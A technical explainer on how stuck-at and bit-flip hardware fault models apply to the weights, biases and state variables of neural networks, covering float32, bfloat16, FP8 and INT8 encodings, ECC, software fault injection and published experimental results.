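# Stuck-at and bit-flip fault models for the weights, biases and state variables of neural networks

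## Hardware faults and the numbers a neural network stores

The stuck-at and bit-flip models are simplified descriptions of how faulty hardware changes the numbers inside a computer. In the stuck-at model, one bit stays at 0 or 1 whatever the machine writes to it. Chip testers devised this model around 1960 to find defective logic circuits. In the bit-flip model, one bit changes once and stays wrong until the machine next writes to it. Memory makers ran into this fault in the 1970s, when stray radiation turned out to be changing stored data. Engineers now apply both models to neural networks, mostly by altering a bit of a stored number in software and checking what the network gets wrong.

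Anyone with a trained network and an ordinary computer can run that experiment thousands of times. It is harder to tell how closely the experiment resembles a real particle strike or a real defect. The resemblance depends a good deal on which number the bit belongs to and where that number is stored.

### What a network stores, and where

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on arrays of numbers, or tensors. In a simple layer each unit computes

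y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are inputs, the w's are weights, b is a bias and f is some simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights and biases, which together make up the network's parameters. Once training is over, the machine normally only reads them.

State variables are the values that the machine rewrites as the network runs or trains. One is the layer output y, which may last for microseconds. A recurrent network also carries a state from each step of a sequence to the next, so a wrong value at one step can affect all the later ones. During training, optimizers in the widely used Adam family also keep two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and some training runs keep a smoothed copy of all the weights. Marin's *HBM optimization*, a guide to saving accelerator memory, treats the averages and the weight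 copy as large enough to be worth moving off the chip's main memory.

That main memory is usually DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. SRAM is closer to the arithmetic, faster and much smaller, and stores each bit in a loop of transistors. The registers are closer still. *How to Think About TPUs*, in the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, describes how weights move on Google's accelerator chips from high-bandwidth memory (HBM, a stack of DRAM) into on-chip vector memory, and then into a grid of multipliers.

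| Value | Where it usually sits | When the machine writes it anew |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases, in use | DRAM, with brief copies in SRAM and the multiplier grid | Once, when the model loads; the copies on every pass |
| Weights and biases, in training | The same | Every training step |
| Layer outputs | Registers and SRAM, with larger ones in DRAM | Every new input |
| Recurrent state | SRAM while in use, DRAM in between | Every step of the sequence |
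| Optimizer averages | DRAM, on the accelerator or its host computer | Every training step |

In a worked problem from How To Scale Your Model, a language model with 200 billion parameters at 16 bits each, spread over 32 chips, occupies 400 gigabytes, or 3.2 trillion bits. Every sampling step has to load all of these bits from HBM, which takes about 10 milliseconds. A wrong weight bit in HBM can therefore enter the calculation up to a hundred times a second until somebody reloads the model. In the simplest case, according to a later chapter, each layer loads its weights onto the chip chunk by chunk and then discards them, so a flipped bit in the on-chip copy disappears with its chunk.

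### Fault, error, failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), provides a standard set of definitions. A failure is a departure from correct service, such as a vision system missing a pedestrian. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a weight with the wrong value. A fault is the cause of the error, such as a broken contact in a memory cell. A fault can lie dormant for a long time before it produces an error, and many errors never become failures because the program either overwrites the wrong value before using it or never uses it. A masked fault is one that changes no output.

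The chain from fault to error to failure repeats at every level. A memory cell that returns the wrong bit has failed, and that failure is a fault for the network that relies on the cell. This is why changing a weight in software is called "fault injection", although strictly speaking the tool introduces an error without its physical cause. The tool does not show whether any physical event would have produced that error.

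*PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering from errors in language-model training, lists three possible outcomes once a hardware fault reaches the software. The output may still be correct, the program may crash or hang, or it may keep running and produce a wrong result without warning, which is called silent data corruption.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault, such as a broken wire, is always present. An intermittent fault, such as a loose connection, comes and goes in the same place (both examples are from Tahoori, 2019, *Reliable Computing I*). A transient fault happens once and leaves no damage, for example when a particle of radiation passes through a memory cell.

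Intermittent faults fit the stuck-at and bit-flip models worst. Gil Tomás, Gracia-Morán and colleagues (2012), in *Studying the effects of intermittent faults on a microcontroller*, trace some of them to manufacturing residue that leaves a memory cell with an unreliable contact. A change in temperature, voltage or clock frequency can switch such a fault on or off. They describe each fault as a burst, defined by the number of activations, the length of each activation and the length of the gaps between them. Neither model describes such a burst, because a stuck-at fault has no gaps and a bit flip doesn't repeat. Gil Tomás et al. name stuck-at and bit-flip as the popular models for permanent and transient faults, respectively, and call the modelling of intermittent faults "a pending issue". Constantinescu (2008), in *Intermittent faults and effects on reliability of integrated circuits*, had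 already remarked that intermittent faults received less attention than particle strikes.

Sources define "intermittent" and "transient" differently. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" for both transient physical faults and hard-to-reproduce design faults, while Meta (2025), describing faults in its own data centres, calls load-dependent problems such as overheating "transient". Here, a fault that returns under load is intermittent.

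### A stuck node in a logic gate

The stuck-at model began as a way to write tests for circuits. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, far too many to try on every chip. If the tester assumes that exactly one line in the circuit is stuck at 0 or 1, there are only two possible faults per line, and a computer can search for inputs that expose each one.

*CMOS IC Fault Models, Physical Defect Coverage, and IDDQ Testing* (Fritzemeier, Hawkins and Soden, 1991) traces the stuck-at fault model to Eldred, who published tests for diode and vacuum-tube logic in 1959. Those tests looked for stuck-at faults, although Eldred did not use the term. Poage wrote about stuck faults in 1963, and by 1966 Armstrong was restricting the analysis to failures that make a wire stick, or appear to stick, at 0 or 1.

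A NAND gate with two inputs shows how it works. The gate outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. Suppose input B is stuck at 1:

| A | B as sent | Correct output | Output with B stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the four input pairs, A = 1 and B = 0, reveals the fault. B must be 0 because a line stuck at 1 causes no error when it is supposed to carry a 1. A must be 1 because when A is 0, the output is 1 whatever happens on B. Test engineers say that setting B to 0 excites the fault and setting A to 1 propagates its error to the output.

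There was a good physical reason to expect stuck-at behaviour in the logic chips of the 1960s. A short circuit to the power supply holds a node at a fixed level. A broken wire could have the same effect because those chips switched by current: when no current flows out of a broken NAND input, the gate behaves as if that input were permanently 1. Fritzemeier and colleagues go on to argue that few defects in later CMOS chips act this way. The stuck-at model was an abstraction even for the 1960s chips, and lecture slides from Stanford include the warning "But don't call it a Defect Model!" A line that is logically stuck at 1 need not be shorted to the supply.

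### A flipped bit in a memory cell

The bit flip has a more physical origin. Rauch, in *Terrestrial radiation induced soft errors in integrated circuits*, recounts that random failures appeared in the late 1970s in a 4-kilobit Intel memory chip that had been on the market since 1974. Two Intel engineers traced the failures to alpha particles passing through the memory array. The particles came from the decay of uranium and thorium, which the packaging contained at the level of parts per million, as May and Woods (1979) explain in *Alpha-particle-induced soft errors in dynamic memories*.

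An alpha particle knocks electrons loose along its path through the silicon, and the electric field around a storage node collects some of that charge. If the collected charge exceeds a threshold called the critical charge, the cell changes state. Rauch lists two other sources, cosmic rays and the reactions they set off in boron-10 inside the chip. IEEE Spectrum's *A Static RAM Says Goodbye to Data Errors* explains that engineers call such errors "soft" because the cell is undamaged and works normally as soon as the machine writes new data to it.

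The bit-flip model describes a single upset memory cell almost literally, but according to *PHOENIX*, one transient fault can disturb anything from one bit to hundreds of lines of memory cells.

### From a circuit node to a bit of a weight

Work on neural networks usually applies both models to stored numbers. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, are typical: they inject flips and stuck bits into the weights of object-detection networks and, separately, into the temporary outputs of the layers. In terms of bit operations, let m be a pattern with a 1 at the chosen position and 0 everywhere else. The stored pattern w then becomes

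- stuck-at-1: w OR m
- stuck-at-0: w AND (NOT m)
- bit flip: w XOR m

For the flip, the machine applies the change once. For a stuck bit, it applies the change again after every write.

A stuck-at fault behaves differently in a stored weight than in a wire. A wire in a working circuit carries a new value every clock cycle, so a stuck wire can be harmless at one moment and harmful the next. A weight keeps its value for as long as the model stays loaded. If the stuck value matches the bit already there, the fault has no effect until new weights are loaded. If it doesn't match, every read returns the same wrong number that a flip of that bit would have produced. The two faults have different effects on values that are rewritten regularly, such as a recurrent state or an optimizer average, because the next write clears a flipped bit but not a stuck one.

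A real stuck cell affects a fixed location in memory, whichever weight is stored there. In the DRAM that holds the model, that location may well hold the same weight for days, so "weight number 5,012 has a stuck bit" is a fair description of the fault. That description does not fit faults in on-chip memory, where successive chunks of weights pass through the same cells and a single bad cell would affect a long series of unrelated weights. Nor does it fit a stuck node inside a multiplier, which stores no weight and can corrupt any product that passes through it.

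Some recent work is closer to the original idea. *Silent Blindness* (2026), a study of malware detectors built in hardware, applies stuck-at faults to decision points, such as the output of a comparator, and uses bit flips only for stored parameters.

Experimenters also have to choose how long a flip lasts. Qutub and colleagues remove each flip after a single image. That suits a flip in a short-lived on-chip copy of a weight, but a flip in main memory would stay until something rewrote the weight. *NAPER* (2025), which proposes a protection scheme for small real-time systems, covers both transient and persistent flips of parameters in caches and main memory.

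### The float32 format

What a wrong bit does to a number depends on how the machine encodes the number. The reference format for neural networks is float32, the 32-bit type in the IEEE 754 standard. It has three fields:

| Field | Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, s | 1 | 0 for positive, 1 for negative |
| Exponent, E | 8 | A whole number from 0 to 255, with a bias of 127 |
| Fraction, F | 23 | The digits after the binary point |

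For E from 1 to 254 the value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/2²³)

Subtracting the bias lets the exponent field, which is never negative, represent very small numbers as well as very large ones. For example, 0.15625, a plausible size for a weight, equals 1.25 × 2⁻³, so the sign bit is 0, the exponent field holds 124 (01111100 in binary), and the fraction field holds 01 followed by 21 zeros. E = 0 encodes zero and the tiniest numbers, and E = 255 encodes infinity or NaN ("not a number"), the result of undefined operations such as 0/0. A change in the exponent field usually multiplies or divides the value by a power of two, while a change in the last fraction bit barely changes it.

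Many networks use bfloat16 instead, which keeps the sign and all 8 exponent bits but only 7 fraction bits. A value can also change format as it moves between memories. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* gives the example of a recurrent layer whose state values take up 32 bits in on-chip memory and 16 bits in HBM. Rounding the state to 16 bits would usually remove the effect of an on-chip flip in the lowest fraction bits.

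### Protection, and errors without a signal

Much of the memory in data-centre hardware uses an error-correcting code (ECC). When the hardware writes a word, it computes check bits from the data and stores them alongside, commonly 8 for every 64 data bits. When it reads the word, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. Any mismatch means that something has changed, and if only one bit is wrong, the pattern of mismatches also gives its position, so the hardware can correct it. The usual scheme, SECDED, corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* uses SECDED as the baseline for comparing better codes. Parity needs only one check bit and detects a single flip, but can't locate it.

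NVIDIA (2023) states that the on-chip SRAM of its graphics processors can have either kind of protection, and that a low rate of uncorrectable errors from background radiation is normal in the parity-protected parts. It also describes spare rows in HBM that replace degrading rows after a reset.

ECC limits which real faults an injected fault can represent. It would normally correct a single flipped bit in DRAM before the error reached the network, so an experiment that flips one there models either unprotected memory or an error that ECC failed to correct. ECC would also correct a single stuck cell on every read, but it could not then correct a second error in the same word. Qutub and colleagues note that designers typically protect only selected elements, to save cost. ECC also protects data only between a write and a read, so if a multiplier produces a wrong product, the memory will encode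 that product and return it unchanged.

Silent data corruption often starts this way. Meta describes it as hardware that miscomputes without leaving detectable traces, often because of defects in the silicon. "Silent" means that no error is reported, though the wrong value may be enormous. Qutub and colleagues count a run that produces infinity or NaN as a detectable error, whereas Meta treats the spread of NaNs through a training cluster as one of the common forms of silent corruption, so rates from different sources may not cover the same events.

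### What each kind of evidence can observe

The number format is enough to calculate exactly how much a fault in any bit position changes a value, but not how likely that change is or how it affects the network's output.

Software injection measures how a fault affects a network's output. The experimenter alters a tensor, runs the network and compares the output with that of a clean run. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) states that injection in a deep-learning library is fast and works without access to the hardware, but is less accurate than injection at a lower level. Software injection cannot reproduce some faults at all. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) gives the example of a flipped bit in a program counter, which changes the instructions a chip carries out and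 corresponds to no particular weight.

Register-transfer-level simulation, which steps through a chip's design clock cycle by clock cycle, can trace a fault from one node to the pattern of wrong values it leaves in a tensor. The simulation is slow and needs the design files, and the experimenter still chooses the initial fault.

In physical tests, researchers disturb working chips by putting them in particle beams, lowering their supply voltage or hitting them with electromagnetic pulses. They record the output but often cannot tell which bit changed first. Measurements on defective parts, both resistive-memory arrays and ordinary logic chips, show how actual defects behave under test, although the tests can detect only the defects they trigger.

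Data-centre records come from machines in normal use, so they are the nearest thing to a count of the hardware errors that occur in practice. However, they omit silent errors that nobody detects.

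## How a stuck or flipped bit changes a floating-point value

To inject a fault into a weight, a program treats the weight's bits as an integer, changes one bit, and reads the result as a floating-point number. The faulty value can be calculated exactly without running the network, which greatly narrows down the faults that could matter. In a typical float32 weight, only one of the 32 bits can make the value enormous, and a stuck-at fault in that bit is harmless unless the bit sticks at 1.

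### Changing a bit in software

With the mask operations introduced earlier, the code for a tensor w and a bit position k is short:

```
bits = reinterpret w as unsigned 32-bit integers
m    = 1 << k                     # a 1 at bit k, 0 everywhere else

bits = bits XOR m    # flip; for a stuck bit, OR m or AND (NOT m)

w_faulty = reinterpret bits as float32
```

Reinterpreting a float32 value as an integer leaves its bits unchanged. For 0.05, this gives 1,028,443,341, or 3D4CCCCD in hexadecimal. Converting 0.05 to an integer would be a mistake, because it gives 0 and loses the bit pattern. A bitwise OR with the hexadecimal mask 40000000 sets bit 30 to 1 and gives 7D4CCCCD, which is about 1.7 × 10³⁷ when read as a float32 number.

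Bit numbers here run from 0, the least significant fraction bit, to 31, the sign, so the exponent occupies bits 23 to 30. Papers number the bits differently. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), a study of hardware attacks on networks, counts from one and calls the top exponent bit (bit 30 here) the 31st. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, count from the sign end and call it the second.

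To simulate a bit error rate p, the program draws a random mask for every weight:

```
mask = 0
for k = 0 to 31:
    hit  = 1 with probability p, otherwise 0
    mask = mask OR (hit << k)
bits = bits XOR mask
```

Fuengfusin and Tamukoh write the same thing as ŵ = f(b(w) ⊕ M), where b gives the bit pattern of a number, f turns a pattern back into a number, ⊕ is XOR and M is the random mask. In a network of 61,706 float32 parameters, the size of one discussed below, a rate of 10⁻⁵ gives about 20 flips on average and a 46% chance of flipping bit 30 in at least one parameter. Some injectors save time by drawing a list of positions and flipping them one by one. The list must exclude repeats, because flipping the same bit twice restores it.

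Random stuck bits need two masks, P for the faulty positions and V for the values at which they stick:

bits = (bits AND NOT P) OR (V AND P)

Both versions usually treat every bit as independent. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive error formulas on that assumption and call it a first-order abstraction that best suits isolated memory upsets. A failed word line or a burst of errors affects many bits together, so the formulas would need extra terms for the correlation between them.

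### When a stuck bit is the same as a flip

A stuck bit in a weight that the network only reads either matches the stored bit and has no effect, or produces the same wrong value as a flip. A stuck-at experiment on such data therefore cannot produce any wrong value that a flip experiment could not. The two differ only in how often each wrong value occurs. If an experimenter picks a bit position and then chooses the polarity by a fair coin toss, half the faults are masked on average, whatever the weights are. Independent stuck-at faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ with random polarity are therefore statistically the same as independent flips at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. This masking may fully explain a result in which a network tolerates twice as many stuck bits as flipped ones.

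*CRAFT* (2023), which proposes protections for new kinds of memory, also notes that the effect of a stuck bit depends on the stored data. *FAQ* (2023) bases a repair method on this dependence. A memory location with a stuck bit can still correctly store any value whose bit in that position matches the stuck one, so the method rounds each weight to the nearest value its location can store.

This equivalence holds only for a constant value. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the counterexample of a wire between two multipliers with bit 29 stuck at 0. The fault turns 1.25 into 1.25 × 2⁻⁶⁴ but leaves 2.25 unchanged, because bit 29 of 2.25 is already 0.

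### Stuck-at-1 raises magnitudes and stuck-at-0 lowers them

Random polarity also obscures a large difference between stuck-at-0 and stuck-at-1 bits. In a float32 number, the exponent field E sits directly above the fraction field F, so reading bits 0 to 30 as one integer and counting upwards gives the magnitudes in increasing order. Each step adds 1 to F and increases the magnitude slightly until F is full. The next step resets F to zero and adds 1 to E, which again increases the magnitude slightly, from (2 − 2⁻²³) × 2^(E − 127) to 2 × 2^(E − 127), where E is the value before the step. The tiny numbers with E = 0 continue the sequence down to zero.

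Changing an exponent or fraction bit from 0 to 1 increases the integer those bits form, and so increases the magnitude, while clearing a bit decreases both. A stuck-at-1 fault in these bits therefore never lowers the magnitude, and a stuck-at-0 fault never raises it. The exceptions are at the top of the range, where E = 255 encodes infinity and NaN.

The size of the change depends on which field the bit is in. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) derive it for bfloat16 in *RangeGuard*, a proposal for protecting accelerator memory, and the same algebra holds for float32. Flipping the sign bit changes x to −x, an error of 2|x|. Flipping a fraction bit changes the value by at most half its magnitude. Flipping the exponent bit with place value 2ᵖ changes the exponent E by 2ᵖ, which multiplies or divides the value by 2 to the power 2ᵖ. The top exponent bit has a place value of 128, so flipping it changes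 the value by a factor of 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

The weight 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so its exponent field holds 122, which is 01111010 in binary. The table lists what a stuck bit does to it:

| Bit | Stored | Polarity that matters | 0.05 becomes | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 (sign) | 0 | stuck-at-1 | −0.05 | −1 |
| 30 | 0 | stuck-at-1 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ | 2¹²⁸ |
| 29 | 1 | stuck-at-0 | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ | 2⁻⁶⁴ |
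| 28 | 1 | stuck-at-0 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2⁻³² |
| 27 | 1 | stuck-at-0 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2⁻¹⁶ |
| 26 | 1 | stuck-at-0 | 0.0002 | 2⁻⁸ |
| 25 | 0 | stuck-at-1 | 0.8 | 2⁴ |
| 24 | 1 | stuck-at-0 | 0.0125 | 2⁻² |
| 23 | 0 | stuck-at-1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 22 (top of fraction) | 1 | stuck-at-0 | 0.034 | 0.69 |
| 0 (end of fraction) | 1 | stuck-at-0 | 0.05 minus 4 billionths | about 1 |

In every row, a stuck-at fault of the opposite polarity has no effect. For example, 0.05 is unchanged if bit 30 is stuck at 0 or bit 29 is stuck at 1.

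A float32 number with a 0 in bit 30, the top exponent bit, has an exponent field of at most 127, so its magnitude is below 2. A weight that starts below 2 in magnitude can therefore reach 2 or more only if bit 30 changes, however many of the other bits are faulty. If bit 30 changes to 1, a weight with magnitude below 1 becomes huge but stays finite. For magnitudes from 1 up to 2, the exponent field goes from 127 to 255, so a magnitude of exactly 1 becomes infinity and any other becomes NaN. From 2 upwards, bit 30 is already 1, so a stuck-at-1 fault there has no effect, while a stuck-at-0 fault shrinks the value to almost nothing.

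Experiments agree with this quite well. *Terminal Brain Damage* found that every flip that wrecked a network's accuracy was from 0 to 1. It attributes this to typical parameters being smaller than 1, so that clearing an exponent bit can change them by at most 1. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) tested flips in the sign and exponent bits of float32 parameters. In two small networks, the top exponent bit accounted for about 93% and 91% of the flips that reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Most of the rest were in bits 25 and 26 (in the numbering used here). The table suggests that this is because small weights often have a 0 in those positions, so a flip there multiplies them by 16 or 256.

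*Terminal Brain Damage* also found that positive parameters were more vulnerable than negative ones. The likelier cause is the function applied after the sum, not the number format, because the magnitude bits behave the same under either sign. Many networks use ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with 0. According to Bacellar and colleagues, ReLU does not reduce a large positive error, but it limits the change from a large negative error to the size of the original output.

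Ait Alama and colleagues found that an exponent bit stuck at 1 can do much more harm than one stuck at 0. They simulated a grid of multipliers using float32, float16 and bfloat16, with one bit at a time stuck in a connecting wire or a weight register. Exponent bits stuck at 0 increased the error by less than 1% in most cases. A top exponent bit stuck at 1, in a wire that carries partial sums, reduced the accuracy of the image classifier VGG16 from 72.7% to 0.1%. They attribute the small effect of stuck-at-0 faults to normalization, which keeps values small enough that the top exponent bits are already 0. That is true of bit 30, the top exponent bit in float32, but the bits just below it are 1 for ordinary weights. Sticking one of those at 0 moves the weight towards zero, which a network can usually tolerate.

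### The same fault in other formats

The damage from a fault in the top exponent bit depends on the number of exponent bits. FP16, the IEEE 16-bit format, has 5 exponent bits and a bias of 15. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) defines two formats in the 8-bit FP8 family. It recommends E4M3, which has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits, for weights and layer outputs, and E5M2 for gradients.

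| Format | Top exponent bit | Factor | 0.05 becomes | 1.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 30 | 2¹²⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁷ | infinity |
| bfloat16 | 14 | 2¹²⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁷ | infinity |
| FP16 | 14 | 2¹⁶ | 3,276 | infinity |
| FP8 E4M3 | 6 | 2⁸ | 13 | 256 |

The E4M3 entries start from 0.0508, the closest E4M3 value to 0.05. E4M3 is the only format in the table without infinities, and it has only one NaN pattern per sign, with all exponent and fraction bits set. Among weights between 1 and 2, only 1.875 therefore becomes NaN when the top exponent bit changes. The others stay finite. For example, 1.0 becomes 256 and 1.75 becomes 448, the largest E4M3 value.

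Because bfloat16 has the same exponent field as float32, it has the same worst fault, but in one of 16 bits rather than one of 32. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of errors in language-model inference, found bfloat16 more vulnerable than FP16 and attributes this to the larger exponent field. FP16 is still vulnerable, however. When the study injected flips into the computations of a Phi model answering yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 62.79% for flips in bit 14 and between 80.46% and 92.89% for flips in any other bit.

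Ko and colleagues introduced errors in one bit position at a time in the weights and layer outputs of Llama-3.2-1B, a bfloat16 language model with about a billion parameters. Errors in the sign or fraction made little difference up to a rate of 10⁻⁵. For the top exponent bit, a rate of 10⁻¹¹ meant 1.5 flips per trial on average, and 10 of 100 trials fell to nearly random guessing, or about one collapse for every 15 flips. A single flip in the top exponent bit can therefore break the model, though it is far from certain to do so.

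Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, looked for fraction bits harmless enough to leave unprotected in memory. In 16 models, they flipped the same bit in every number of a tensor at once, mostly in intermediate values such as attention scores. The lowest 15 bits of float32, 6 of FP16 and 4 of bfloat16 were safe for all the models. Flipping the highest of these bits changes a value by at most 0.2% in float32, 3% in FP16 and 6% in bfloat16. Since larger changes were safe in the other two formats, the float32 limit looks cautious.

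Faults affect integer weights differently. INT8 weights are whole numbers from −128 to 127 in two's complement, where the top bit counts for −128, and the network multiplies them by a scale factor to recover the real weights. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.5 and the scale maps it to 127. Then 0.05 becomes 13. A stuck-at-1 sign bit turns 13 into 13 − 128 = −115, or about −0.45. The faulty weight has the wrong sign and nine times the original magnitude, but its magnitude is still smaller than that of the layer's largest weight.

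The float32 rule that stuck-at-0 is the mild case also fails for INT8. Small negative numbers in two's complement start with several 1s, so clearing a bit can increase the magnitude. For example, the weight −13 has the pattern 11110011. If its sign bit sticks at 0, the value becomes +115, and if bit 6 sticks at 0, it becomes −77.

Bacellar and colleagues sum up the contrast by calling integer errors additive and floating-point errors multiplicative. For B-bit integer weights and a small bit error rate p, the expected squared error in a unit's output is approximately

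p × (4ᴮ − 1)/3 × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

where the x's are the inputs. The weights drop out: a flip in a given position moves a large weight and a small one by the same amount. For B = 8 the middle factor is 21,845, and the sign bit alone contributes 128² = 16,384 of that, or three quarters. For floating-point weights no such tidy formula exists, since the result depends on which exponent bits each weight happens to have set, and the authors have to leave infinity and NaN out of the average altogether.

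Integer formats are most vulnerable in the scale factor. A whole layer often shares one scale, normally a floating-point number, and one zero-point, an integer offset that the network subtracts from each weight. A flip in the scale's exponent rescales every weight in the layer. But in a layer with 10,000 INT8 weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero-point, a random flip has only about one chance in 2,000 of hitting the scale or the zero-point. An injector that flips bits only in the weight tensor never hits either.

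### Every bit of a small network

In *Bi-LORD*, Azziz, Ruospo and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which bits matter from the stored values alone, then checked the prediction by running the network. They trained three versions of LeNet-5, a small image classifier with 61,706 parameters, on the MNIST handwritten digits. One version used float32 and two used posits, a newer number format, at 32 and 16 bits. All three reached about 90% accuracy, which is low for this task (a LeNet-5 in another study discussed below reached 99%), so the networks may have had less margin than usual.

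First they flipped each bit of each parameter in turn and recorded only the new value. This requires almost two million flips for float32, but it takes little compute because the network never runs. They describe the faults as permanent bit flips, meaning stuck-at faults that are not masked.

All the parameters were smaller than 1, so bit 30 always held a 0 and flipping it always multiplied the value by 2¹²⁸. No single flip could produce infinity or NaN. Bits 29 to 27 always held a 1, so flipping bit 29 divided every parameter by 2⁶⁴. Bit 26 also held a 1, with occasional exceptions that must be parameters below 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008.

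Earlier studies had mostly measured such changes by relative error, |w′ − w| / |w|, where w is the correct value and w′ the faulty one. Azziz and colleagues prefer the plain ratio r = w′/w. The relative error equals |r − 1|, and for a parameter such as 0.05 the two compare as follows:

| Flipped bit | Ratio r | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 31 (sign) | −1 | 2 |
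| 29 | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.000 |
| 26 | 0.0039 | 0.996 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Shrinking a weight by a factor of 256 or 2⁶⁴ produces practically the same relative error, close to 100%, because the weight loses nearly all of its value in both cases. The ratio between the original and faulty values distinguishes the two. One argument for the ratio as the better indicator is that weights act as multipliers.

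The accuracy tests support only half of that argument. The tests covered each of the 32 bit positions in float32, with 600 faults per position injected one at a time into randomly chosen parameters, and used 500 test images for classification. At least half the faults in bit 30 caused a serious loss of accuracy. Faults in the other positions had little or no effect apart from a few outliers, and those in bits 0 to 20 caused no significant loss. Faults in bits 29 to 26, which produce tiny ratios, also seemed to do no significant harm. When a weight shrinks to nothing, a sum of many terms loses one term, and the resulting error is the size of that term. The ratio therefore describes the change in the number more accurately, but relative error, which is near 1 for all the shrunken weights, was a fair guide to how little they mattered.

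The posit results are more complicated. A posit has a sign, a regime, a 2-bit exponent and a fraction. The regime is a run of identical bits that ends at the first different bit, and its length sets the number's rough size in steps of 2⁴. A positive posit has the value (1 + f) × 2^(4r + e), where f is the fraction, e is the exponent, and r is −k for a run of k zeros or k − 1 for a run of k ones. In a 32-bit posit, 0.05 starts with 0 for the sign, 001 for the regime (so r = −2) and 11 for the exponent.

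If bit 30 of a posit weight of 0.05 flips, the regime becomes 10, a run of length one, all the later fields move up by one place, and the value changes to 14.4. If the sign bit flips instead, the value becomes −22.4, because the regime and exponent count in the opposite direction in a negative posit. Either change is bad for a weight of 0.05, but both values are far smaller in magnitude than 10³⁷.

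Azziz and colleagues injected 8,200 faults into the 32-bit posit network, and the damage was again concentrated in the top bits, this time both 31 and 30. There were more outliers than in float32, and they did more harm. Some came from faults that made the value smaller, all of them in biases. They suggest that biases may be more critical than weights when a fault reduces the value. This could well be true, since a bias is added to its sum on every input, whereas a weight has no effect when its input is 0. But a LeNet-5 of this size has only 236 biases, so 8,200 random faults would hit biases only about 31 times. When they tested the 1,000 posit faults with the most extreme ratios, most of those with very large ratios reduced accuracy, and those with very small ratios did not.

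### Choices in the injection code that change the result

The effect of a bit flip depends on the format the weight is in when the bit flips. A weight may be stored in memory as FP16 but converted to float32 for the calculation. If the top exponent bit of 0.05 flips while the weight is in FP16, the value becomes 3,276. If the program converts the weight to float32 first and then flips the top exponent bit, the value becomes 1.7 × 10³⁷, which no fault in the FP16 memory could have caused. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh avoid this error by flipping bits in the storage format, which is float32, FP16 or an 8-bit fixed-point format, and doing all the arithmetic in float32.

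*SpikeFI* (2024), a fault-injection tool for spiking networks (which communicate in pulses), uses a similar method for integer memories. It quantizes the weight to N bits, flips the chosen bits and converts the result back to a real number. Quantization rounds the weight even if no bit flips, so the fair comparison is with a fault-free network whose weights are rounded the same way.

The effect of a fault can also depend on how software later converts the value to another format. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of test values for number formats, records two results for converting 1,000 to E4M3, whose maximum is 448. A convention used on AMD and Tenstorrent hardware returns 448, while a widely used Python library returns NaN. The standard permits both. The same fault, injected in a wider format before conversion to E4M3, could therefore produce a large but usable weight under one convention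 and NaN under the other.

Some programs replace values that a fault has turned into infinity or NaN. In *MoRS*, a study of memory errors at low voltage, Yüksel, Salami and colleagues (2021) replaced such weights with either 0 or 1. Their LeNet-5 was more resilient with 0. They suggest that this is related to the MNIST images, in which the digits are 1s on a background of 0s. A simpler possible explanation is that 0 removes the weight's effect, while 1 is larger than almost any weight the network would have learned. Neither replacement catches a finite value such as 1.7 × 10³⁷, which may still overflow later, since multiplying it by any input above about 20 gives infinity. In the same study, errors clustered in the first cells of the memory rows, so storing a weight's most significant bit there made the network less resilient.

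Excluding a single bit position from the faults can matter more than any of this. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh assume that something else protects the top exponent bit, so they never flip it. They also scale the weights up to just under 2 before storage and scale them back afterwards. With this scaling, their float32 ResNet-50, an image classifier, still reached 53.78% accuracy at a bit error rate of 10⁻³, compared with 76.15% without faults. Ko and colleagues allowed flips at every bit position in both the weights and layer outputs of a bfloat16 ResNet-50, and most runs had close to zero accuracy at a rate of 10⁻⁷. The set-ups differ in other ways, but a gap of four orders of magnitude in error rate is about what one would expect from that one bit.

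"Stuck-at" sometimes refers to a whole value rather than a single bit. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (2019) simulates stuck-at-0 faults by multiplying whole weights and layer outputs by 0. Resistive memories store a weight as an electrical conductance, and work on them commonly assumes that a stuck cell fixes the whole weight at one end of its range, as *FTT-NAS* (Ning, Ge and colleagues, 2020) does. *STAR* (2026) fixes stuck weights at either 0 or twice the layer's largest value.

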